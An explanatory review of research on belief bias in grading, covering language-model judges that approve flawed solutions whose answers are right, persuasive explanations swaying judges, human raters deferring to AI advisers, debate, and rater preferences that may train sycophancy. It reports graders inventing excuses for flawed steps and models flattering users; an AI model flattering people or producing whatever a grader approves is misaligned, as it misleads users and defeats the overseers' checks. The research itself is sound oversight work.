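Developers often use language models to grade solutions written by other models. A worked solution in mathematics or physics is a much longer argument than a syllogism, and the grader can often check its conclusion by solving the problem itself. A grader that approved every solution whose answer matched its own would usually be right, because correct answers mostly come from correct reasoning. A grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions is therefore weak evidence that it judges the reasoning.

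Researchers test this by putting an error in the reasoning, keeping the final answer correct, and checking whether the grader still approves. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PRIME*. A student asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The area is also 4π, so a grader that checks only the answer will approve the solution.

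The syllogism experiments paired both valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Worked solutions don't allow this, because sound reasoning from the facts in the problem can't lead to a wrong answer. So researchers can't measure how well graders tell good reasoning from bad when the answer is wrong. They can compare how often graders approve flawed solutions that reach the right answer and flawed solutions that reach a wrong one, but a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution.

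### Planted errors

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems, all with the original correct answer. They used four kinds of flaw, in roughly equal numbers:

- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information it had not been given.
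- They had a model write a circular solution, which asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Their instructions were to judge only the reasoning and to give a 3 only if it had no flaws.

All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to 90.5–96.6% of sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. But when a flawed solution had the right answer, OpenAI's o1 gave it full marks 74.8% of the time, GPT-5 48.4% and DeepSeek R1 46.3%. Claude Fable 5 (16.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.1%) had the lowest rates. The other four models, including GPT-6 Astra, fell between 21.1% and 46.3%.

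Part of the difference between right and wrong answers may come from the errors themselves. The solutions with wrong answers contained mistakes such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula, which may be easier to spot than a missing step. To check that graders weren't just reacting to the style of these solutions, Sun and colleagues made 240 new ones that imitated the style of the originals. Five models still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them, but the kinds of error still differed.

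Some of the planted flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between stops. The edited solution says that 40 miles remained after the first stop and that he rode 25 miles between the stops. It doesn't show the subtraction of 15 from 40, an omission many teachers would forgive. The grading instructions did mention logical leaps, but none of their six worked examples lost marks for a missing step. All nine models did badly on solutions with missing steps, and people who graded a sample of the easier ones did little better than chance.

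One of the circular solutions concerns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation that the solution doesn't contain. But the solution also notes that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is a fair check of the answer. The approval rates therefore partly reflect how lenient graders are about presentation.

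### Confirming the answer

To investigate why graders approved flawed solutions, Sun and colleagues examined the reasoning that the graders wrote before giving a mark, or a summary of it where the developer doesn't release the full text. Graders often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then approved the flawed steps. Sometimes they missed the flaw. At other times they noticed something odd and made up a justification, as DeepSeek R1 did when it wrote that Henry's missing subtraction had been done "internally". When the answer was wrong, graders still often solved the problem first, but they mostly didn't excuse the flaws.

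Another language model classified most of this working. The researchers classified 100 examples by hand and found that the grader had solved the problem first in 38. It missed the flaw in 23, explained it away in 12 and rejected the solution in 65. The classifying model agreed with the researchers about three-quarters of the time. But its instructions defined "independent solving" as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps. Neglect was part of the definition, so the classification can't show that solving the problem first makes a grader neglect the reasoning.

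In a further experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that four openly available models had approved and added 1 to each final answer, changing nothing else. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the model's activations at the answer with those from the altered version, between 52% and 86% of the verdicts reversed. The models were right to reject a wrong answer, but the reasoning was already flawed when they approved it, so their approval must have depended on the answer.

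Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a solution was sound. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was about 89% accurate on solutions like those in its training data, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had approved. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning. But the classifier was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly, so it may have been predicting the model's verdict rather than whether the solution was sound. A second classifier, also trained on wrongly approved solutions, did little better than chance on them.

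Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, have a similar weakness. One with 7 billion parameters rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. To avoid paying people to label every step, developers often have a language model continue from a step many times, and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a bad step and still reach the right answer, so a step can score well even if it doesn't follow from the steps before it.

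### An audit in three languages

Adding 1 to an answer makes it wrong and also makes it disagree with the reasoning above it. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) separated these two effects in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, which audits CoT-Pass@k, a measure of how well models reason. The older measure, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a model acting as judge also approves its reasoning.

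The study used 720 correct solutions to problems from competitions and school exams, in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and four altered versions of each. Each of three judges graded every version three times, and its majority verdict counted. The original work on CoT-Pass@k also used one of these judges, R1-distill. The table shows how often each judge accepted each version, with approximate figures for deleted reasoning.

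| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong value used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Errors that left the final answer correct made little or no difference. A wrong final answer lowered the scores of V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 by 47 to 98 percentage points, depending on the set of problems, and those of R1-distill by 15 to 27.

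The vehicle problem illustrates the last two rows. A correct solution says "3t = 60, so t = 20" and gives the answer 20. Changing only the final answer leaves "t = 20" in place but gives the answer 21. Using the wrong value throughout produces "3t = 60, so t = 21" and the answer 21, which adds a false step to the wrong answer. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted this last version more often than the one with only the final answer changed, although a judge that checked the mathematics should accept it less often.

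V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 must have done more than solve the problem and compare answers; they were also influenced by whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. A grader that only compared answers would reject both versions equally often, because they have the same wrong answer. R1-distill was not influenced by this agreement, and it accepted most wrong answers in both versions.

The changed number in the middle is weaker evidence. It was only slightly off, in a solution that could run to thousands of words, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand that later steps depended on it. A judge might reasonably treat it as a typo. A missing quarter of the reasoning is harder to excuse, although a long solution may have reached its answer before the missing part.

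These results are a problem for CoT-Pass@k because it already discards attempts with wrong answers, so the judge is needed only to catch bad reasoning behind right answers. In the audit, these judges mostly missed such errors. The judge also has little effect on the scores of recent models. With 64 attempts per problem, CoT-Pass@k was on average 19.7 points lower than Pass@k for an older generation of models but only 4.1 points lower for a newer one.

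But the reasoning did affect the judges' verdicts on unaltered solutions. Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of the newer models' solutions with correct answers but only 61.6% of the older models', so its verdicts must have depended on something besides whether the answer was right. The audit doesn't establish whether its rejections were justified.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Wang and colleagues tested graders on errors that models had made on their own. Their benchmark, PRIME, has 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering. Experts labelled whether each final answer was correct and whether the reasoning properly led to it. The graders saw the correct answer.

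Most graders were better at judging the answer than the whole solution. CompassVerifier, a model designed to check answers, was right about the answer 88.7% of the time and about the whole solution 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for whole solutions, 88.6%. Wang and colleagues also tested eight of the smaller graders on solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. CompassVerifier caught 4.7% of these, and the best of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 45.9%.

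These solutions were unusually hard to grade. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only those that received mixed verdicts. This removed every solution with a flaw that the model reliably caught. Graders would probably catch more flaws in an ordinary sample.

Even an imperfect check on the reasoning seems useful in training. Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, either rewarding any solution with a correct answer or also requiring GPT-OSS-120B to approve the reasoning. Checking the reasoning raised average scores across seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger one. The larger model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 28.9% to 37.1%, but its score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

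The benchmark scores measure how many final answers are correct. They show that rewarding good reasoning can help models get more answers right, but not how much the rewards improved the reasoning.

### When an explanation makes an answer more acceptable

A grader may also approve a wrong answer because the explanation for it sounds good. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using models that interpret both images and text. Each judge saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the accompanying explanation. The table gives the average rates at which 14 judges rejected 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

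| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Each of the three explanations made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In the terms used for syllogisms, the criterion fell by about 0.4, while average sensitivity did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the additional right answers accepted largely offset the additional wrong ones, so accuracy alone would barely show the effect.

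Judges accepted answers slightly less often when the explanation was vague text that could have accompanied any answer, and much less often when it was taken from a different question. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given a plausible explanation.

An explanation can be good evidence for an answer, so being swayed by one is not always a mistake. But in this experiment, a model had written supportive explanations for both right and wrong answers. The presence of a plausible explanation therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed the verdict.

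This is the reverse of belief bias, since the argument affects how the grader judges the answer. But the two could reinforce each other if a fluent explanation makes an answer seem right and the grader then approves the explanation because the answer seems right.

Cai and colleagues found that judges who first answered the question themselves rejected about 13% more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. But solving the problem first doesn't reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer, and it may make the grader less likely to check for it.

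### How often right answers have bad arguments

Planted errors show what graders can miss, but they may overstate how often the problem arises. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from three leading models and looked for the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error. Most of these errors did not undermine the argument for the answer:

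- Eight were in an approach that the model later abandoned or corrected.
- Seven were in additional claims that the answer did not depend on.
- Seven were slips in calculation or algebra too small to affect the answer.
- Two left the solution without a valid argument for its answer.

In one of the last two, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The frequency also falls, so the answer was correct by luck.

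By this count, about 1% of right answers lacked a valid argument. Other researchers have found much higher rates. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students mark solutions to competition problems by two older models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Only 58 of 117 right answers had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. Wang and colleagues report that 17% of the responses they first collected had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

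The two studies used different models, problems and marking standards. Guo and colleagues failed a solution for a guess or an unjustified step, as is normal for an olympiad. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing justification as an error if the claim was plausible. Their figure may also be too low, because the people and models who labelled the solutions could see the correct answers, which Yeadon and colleagues say may have made subtle errors easier to miss. The labels could therefore reflect the same bias they are meant to detect.

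The damage a lenient grader does depends heavily on the share of right answers that have flawed reasoning. Suppose a grader approves 95% of sound solutions and 50% of flawed solutions with right answers. If 1% of right answers have flawed reasoning, only about one in 190 of the solutions it approves will be flawed. If half do, about one in three will be. Training could also raise this share over time if models learn to produce whatever solutions the grader approves, but these counts don't measure that effect.

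### Right answers and expected answers

Most of these experiments vary whether the answer is correct, whereas belief bias depends on how likely the answer seemed to the grader before it read the argument. The correct answer is also the one that seems likely when the grader can solve the problem or has a reliable answer key. The models that Sun and colleagues tested could solve nearly all of the original problems, so they would usually have expected the right answer. Such a grader shows belief bias if it is told to judge only the reasoning but approves a bad argument because the answer matches its own.

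On harder problems, a grader may expect the wrong answer. It might then accept a bad argument for that answer and reject a good argument for the correct one. Answer keys can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from a well-known test and judged 16 of the official answers to be incorrect or physically defective.

They also ran an experiment that changed the graders' expectations but not the solutions. Seven models looked for errors in 82 solutions with wrong answers. When told that the wrong answer was known to be correct, the models reported errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate of the seven when given no answer, went from reporting errors in 83% of the solutions to 19%.

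A grader who trusts the answer key should be less suspicious of a solution whose answer matches it, because only 16% of the solutions with right answers contained an error, compared with 45% of the full set of 237. But in 177 cases a model had already identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong, and when given the false key, it passed the same solution in 98 of them. A right answer doesn't make a false step true, and the instructions had warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

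The effect also worked in the other direction. When the models were given a false key that contradicted a sound solution, the rate at which they reported errors rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new reports, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. This is easier to defend, since a correct key would mean the solution had a mistake somewhere.

Graders that can run code and inspect files can also be misled by false expectations. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that these graders reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts when a note falsely claimed that an expert had already passed or failed the work.

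In both experiments, the expectation came from a source the grader had some reason to trust, so the results may partly reflect deference to authority. To test the effect of a grader's own expectations, researchers could first have it attempt each problem many times and treat the share of attempts that reach an answer as its prior for that answer. They could then have it grade equally flawed arguments for answers with high and low priors, including wrong answers that it often reaches.

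## People judging answers from AI systems

Developers ask people to judge AI answers in order to learn something they don't already know, but a rater who is right most of the time can still tell them very little.

Suppose a language model writes 200 answers (the numbers here are invented). A hundred look plausible, and 80 of those are right. The other hundred look implausible, and 30 of those are right. A rater who approves every answer that looks plausible and rejects the rest will judge 80 of the first group and 70 of the second correctly, so she is 75% accurate.

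She approves 80 of the 110 right answers and 20 of the 90 wrong ones, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for someone who knows nothing else about the answer. A developer who already knows how plausible the answers look learns nothing from her, because she approves every plausible answer, right or wrong. Among those answers, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Suppose a second rater checks the reasoning and approves 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, however plausible they look. Like the first rater, she is 75% accurate, but her approval triples the odds that an answer is right even for a developer who already knows how plausible it looks. The table shows the chance that an answer is right before and after each rater approves it.

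| Answer | Before any verdict | After approval by the rater who goes by plausibility | After approval by the rater who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Looks implausible | 30% | (she approves none) | 56% |

Each rater makes 50 mistakes in 200 verdicts, but the mistakes have different effects in training. The first rater's verdicts reward 20 wrong answers that look plausible and penalise 30 right ones that look implausible, so a reward model trained on them will learn to score plausibility. The second rater's mistakes don't depend on plausibility, so extra raters can correct them. If five raters like the second make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, whereas five raters like the first will all make the same mistakes and their majority will still be right only 75% of the time.

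A rater's overall accuracy doesn't show whether she checked the answers. To find out, a developer has to compare her verdicts on right and wrong answers that look equally plausible.

### One AI adviser

Raters often have less knowledge of a subject than the AI system they are judging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test whether such raters can catch the system's mistakes. In both, an AI adviser recommended an answer, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

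The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and the probability that it was correct, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and gave a new probability.

The experiment also tested two ways to improve participants' judgement. Half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. Half knew they could earn a £6 bonus, which depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning would become more accurate.

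Participants were right 55% of the time before they questioned the AI and 71% of the time afterwards, which was still less often than the AI on its own. The probability they gave to the AI's answer being right rose from 53% to 81%, which multiplied the odds by about 3.8.

Much of that movement was reasonable. If an adviser picks the right one of two answers 75% of the time, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone with no idea of the answer should go from 50% to 75% confidence in that choice, even on the questions the adviser gets wrong. The conversations should also have helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and they did to some extent. Participants multiplied the odds they gave the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

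We can estimate from the results how well a participant's agreement predicted that the AI was right. Each person faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. The AI was right about 80% of the time when a participant agreed with its answer and about 59% of the time when they disagreed, compared with 75% overall. (These estimates assume that few people finished at exactly 50%.) Disagreement was a useful warning, but anyone who rejected the AI's answer because of it would have done worse than by trusting the AI.

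Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant avoided the AI's mistake. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the AI in several ways. Catching contradictions would not work against a system that was consistently wrong.

Reading arguments for both answers made people defer less to the AI. People who read the arguments multiplied the odds of the AI's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who did not. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. The bonus made no clear difference, but it did not reward participants for getting their own answers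 right.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better means to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. One group also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. The last 39 participants earned an extra $15 for each question they got right.

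The lists did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, who had no bonus for accuracy, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The participants' own research roughly doubled the odds they gave to correct answers. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after their research than before. This happened even among those who earned money for being right.

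Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants believed the AI was probably right because the researchers had told them so, and this would have led them to favour whichever answer it gave. A rater with belief bias would instead favour the answer she found plausible herself. The experiments recorded participants' initial probabilities, but the analysis concerns how far people moved towards the AI's answer, not whether they thought the AI's argument was better when they already agreed with its answer.

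Another, simpler explanation for the rise in confidence is that web searches may also be misleading on the questions that misled GPT-4. To rule this out, researchers would need many people to investigate the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people, who were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

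These ten were no more accurate than the others, but their verdicts might be more useful. Suppose someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer is right 73% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the two agree, their answer is right about 89% of the time. In practice, some questions will be hard for both, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a developer who wants an independent check should ask raters for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

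In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that, on factual questions, people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy adds information only when the person knows something the model doesn't, which will happen less often as models improve.

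How much people trust AI in general also affects how many of its errors they catch. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people's attitudes to AI and, a week later, invited them to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Among the 2,784 participants, attitude to AI predicted performance better than anything else measured, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. People also corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and bonuses had no consistent effect. As in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the relevant belief was about the source of the answer.

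### Two AI advisers

An adviser who argues for one answer gives a rater little help in finding that answer's faults. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, which many people have firm opinions about.

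The researchers screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge first said whether a specific claim was true and how confident she was. She then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, all of them versions of GPT-4o, and could ask them questions. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser. The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

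| Judges | Accuracy with debate, before and after | Accuracy with one adviser, before and after | Advantage of debate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2-point gain for mainstream judges compares debate with the single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and about half of the gain came from the single adviser lowering it by 7.5 points. Sceptical judges improved by a similar 7.0 points with debate, but they also improved by 5.0 points with a single adviser. Their 4.7-point advantage from debate over the single adviser was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

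The single adviser in this experiment was easy to outperform because it had to argue for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, advisers chose their own side and were right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues report that they know of no published test in which people judging debates did better than people with an adviser that chose its own side, when that adviser was a leading modern model.

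Rahman and colleagues also split the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser argued for what the judge already believed. We can use their figures to make a table like the one for syllogisms, showing how often judges ended up agreeing with the adviser.

| | Judge already agreed | Judge had disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser argued for the right answer** | 90% | 75% |
| **Adviser argued for the wrong answer** | 81% | 51% |

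Judges were more likely to accept the adviser's answer if they already agreed with it, by 15 percentage points when the adviser was right and by 30 when it was wrong. This resembles belief bias, which also has a larger effect on bad arguments. But the judges were deciding whether the claim was true, so their prior beliefs should have affected their verdicts even if they all judged the argument the same way.

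In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges changed their minds in about 60% of sessions when the adviser disagreed with their initial belief, and mainstream judges who had started out right gave up the right answer 60% of the time. With a single adviser, these judges suffered more from being too easily persuaded than from holding on to their beliefs. The paper says that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but its figures suggest that it more often led judges to give in.

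Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on less familiar subjects. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that someone had or had not built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. They chose again after either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a conversation with one copy that argued for one side.

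The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Three of them tested people judging alone:

| Experiment | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| One adviser, same question afterwards | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

In the first experiment, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. With debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people whose initial general belief was wrong, and from 62% to 70% among those whose belief was right. Neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself.

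The group also started below 50%, so its accuracy was still close to chance after improving. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy of 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%. The result is better evidence that debate can change mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit transferred to related questions is weakly supported. Participants in that experiment answered different questions before and after the debate, so the test compared their final accuracy of 58.4% with chance. The difference was not significant. The similar final accuracy in the two debate experiments doesn't establish transfer either, because the true difference between them could plausibly have been as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

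The single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy, so a developer who gave more weight to confident raters would have gained nothing from the increase. Confidence was more informative after debates. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of verdicts given with confidence of at least 85.

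### Preferring answers that agree

In training, raters usually choose between answers instead of deciding whether a claim is true. They may favour answers that agree with the user, which would encourage sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 choices between two answers, taken from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

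They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those comparisons. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points with everything else equal. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

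A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when Claude 2 rated the misconception as more likely to be true. This is roughly what we would expect if raters favoured plausible conclusions, but the experiment did not measure how plausible the workers found the claims. The workers also could not look anything up, so those who preferred a well-written false answer to a well-written true one may just not have known which was true.

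The closest later replication, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), supports a more qualified conclusion. It examined the same public dataset and two others, using a language model to score how far each answer endorsed the user's claim. The model also judged whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Margin |
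|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (used in 2023) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when one answer agreed more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both datasets. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters teach models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

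These analyses concern the user's beliefs, which may differ from the rater's. In Chatbot Arena, the user is also the rater, so a preference for agreement could be a preference for what the rater already believes. For HH-RLHF, workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, and may have favoured agreement because they thought a user would like it. Neither analysis can distinguish these motives, because the datasets don't record what the raters believed.

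Experiments with live conversations can record what people believe before they see an AI system's answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked 200 people for their opinions on three policies, such as a four-day working week, and then had them discuss the policies with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions. Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had written.

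In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the version that prioritised accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the one without instructions. Participants rated the assistant as a whole, mostly on questions with no correct answer, so the ratings may reflect its manner more than its arguments.

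*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also suggests that people can prefer an assistant without thinking its advice is better. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who asks only which answer people prefer will miss this difference.

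### An experiment that would measure belief bias in raters

To find out how much raters favour arguments for answers they expect, an experimenter would have to measure what raters expect, vary the quality of the arguments independently of those expectations, and ask raters to judge the arguments rather than the answers. Mathematical problems would suit this well because experts can agree on whether a solution is sound.

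Before reading any solution, the raters would see each problem with several possible answers and estimate the probability that each answer is correct. They would preferably do this some days earlier, so that they were less likely to defend their estimates.

They would then judge solutions that all reached the right answer, some with sound reasoning and some with flawed reasoning. Half the answers would be what most people expect, and half would be surprising. For example, in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over half, much higher than most people guess. A sound solution is to multiply the chances that each new person has a different birthday from everyone before, then subtract the result from 1. A flawed solution might be that 23 people form 253 pairs, which is more than half of 365, so the chance must be more than half. The same reasoning would give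 the wrong answer for 20 people, who form 190 pairs but have only a 41% chance of a shared birthday.

Some solutions also need to have wrong answers, or raters might notice that every answer is right and stop considering the answers. The proportion of sound solutions should be the same for expected and surprising answers, so that an answer's plausibility gives no clue to the quality of the solution. Raters should know this, because otherwise they could reasonably treat a surprising answer as a sign of bad reasoning.

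Each rater would say whether the reasoning established the answer. Half of the raters would also say how likely the answer was to be right, to test whether asking the second question reduces belief bias.

Suppose the raters approved right answers at these invented rates:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected answer** | 90% | 60% |
| **Surprising answer** | 75% | 35% |

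On average, good reasoning raises approval by 35 percentage points and an expected answer raises it by 20. On the measures used for syllogisms, sensitivity is about 1.03 for expected answers and 1.06 for surprising ones, and the criterion is −0.77 for expected answers and −0.14 for surprising ones. These raters would be about equally good at telling good reasoning from bad in both cases, but much readier to approve solutions whose answers they expected. The full analysis would use each person's own probabilities instead of two broad groups, and would allow for differences between raters and between problems.

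The experiment would need nearly 400 verdicts on flawed solutions with expected answers, and as many on flawed solutions with surprising answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 60%. It would need more if each rater gave several verdicts, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

The table shows which parts of this design the existing studies had.

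| Study | Rater's belief measured first | Argument quality varied separately from plausibility | Right answers with flawed reasoning included by design | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Yes, as a probability | No | No | Which answer was right |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, with confidence | No | No | Whether a claim was true |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes, with confidence | No | No | Which statement was true |
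| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | Which answer was better |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | No | No | No | Which answer was better |
| Naveed and Fain | Yes, as an opinion | No | No | The assistant |
| Beck and colleagues | Only attitude to AI | No | No | Whether a figure needed correcting |

None of these studies could estimate the effects of belief and argument quality separately. In the three that measured people's beliefs about specific answers, participants then judged which answer was right, and their beliefs should count in that judgment.

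Much of the material for a better experiment already exists. Researchers testing models as graders have made hundreds of flawed solutions with right answers, and experiments on political arguments have varied argument quality while measuring belief. An experimenter could ask human raters what answer they expect, then give them some of the flawed solutions.
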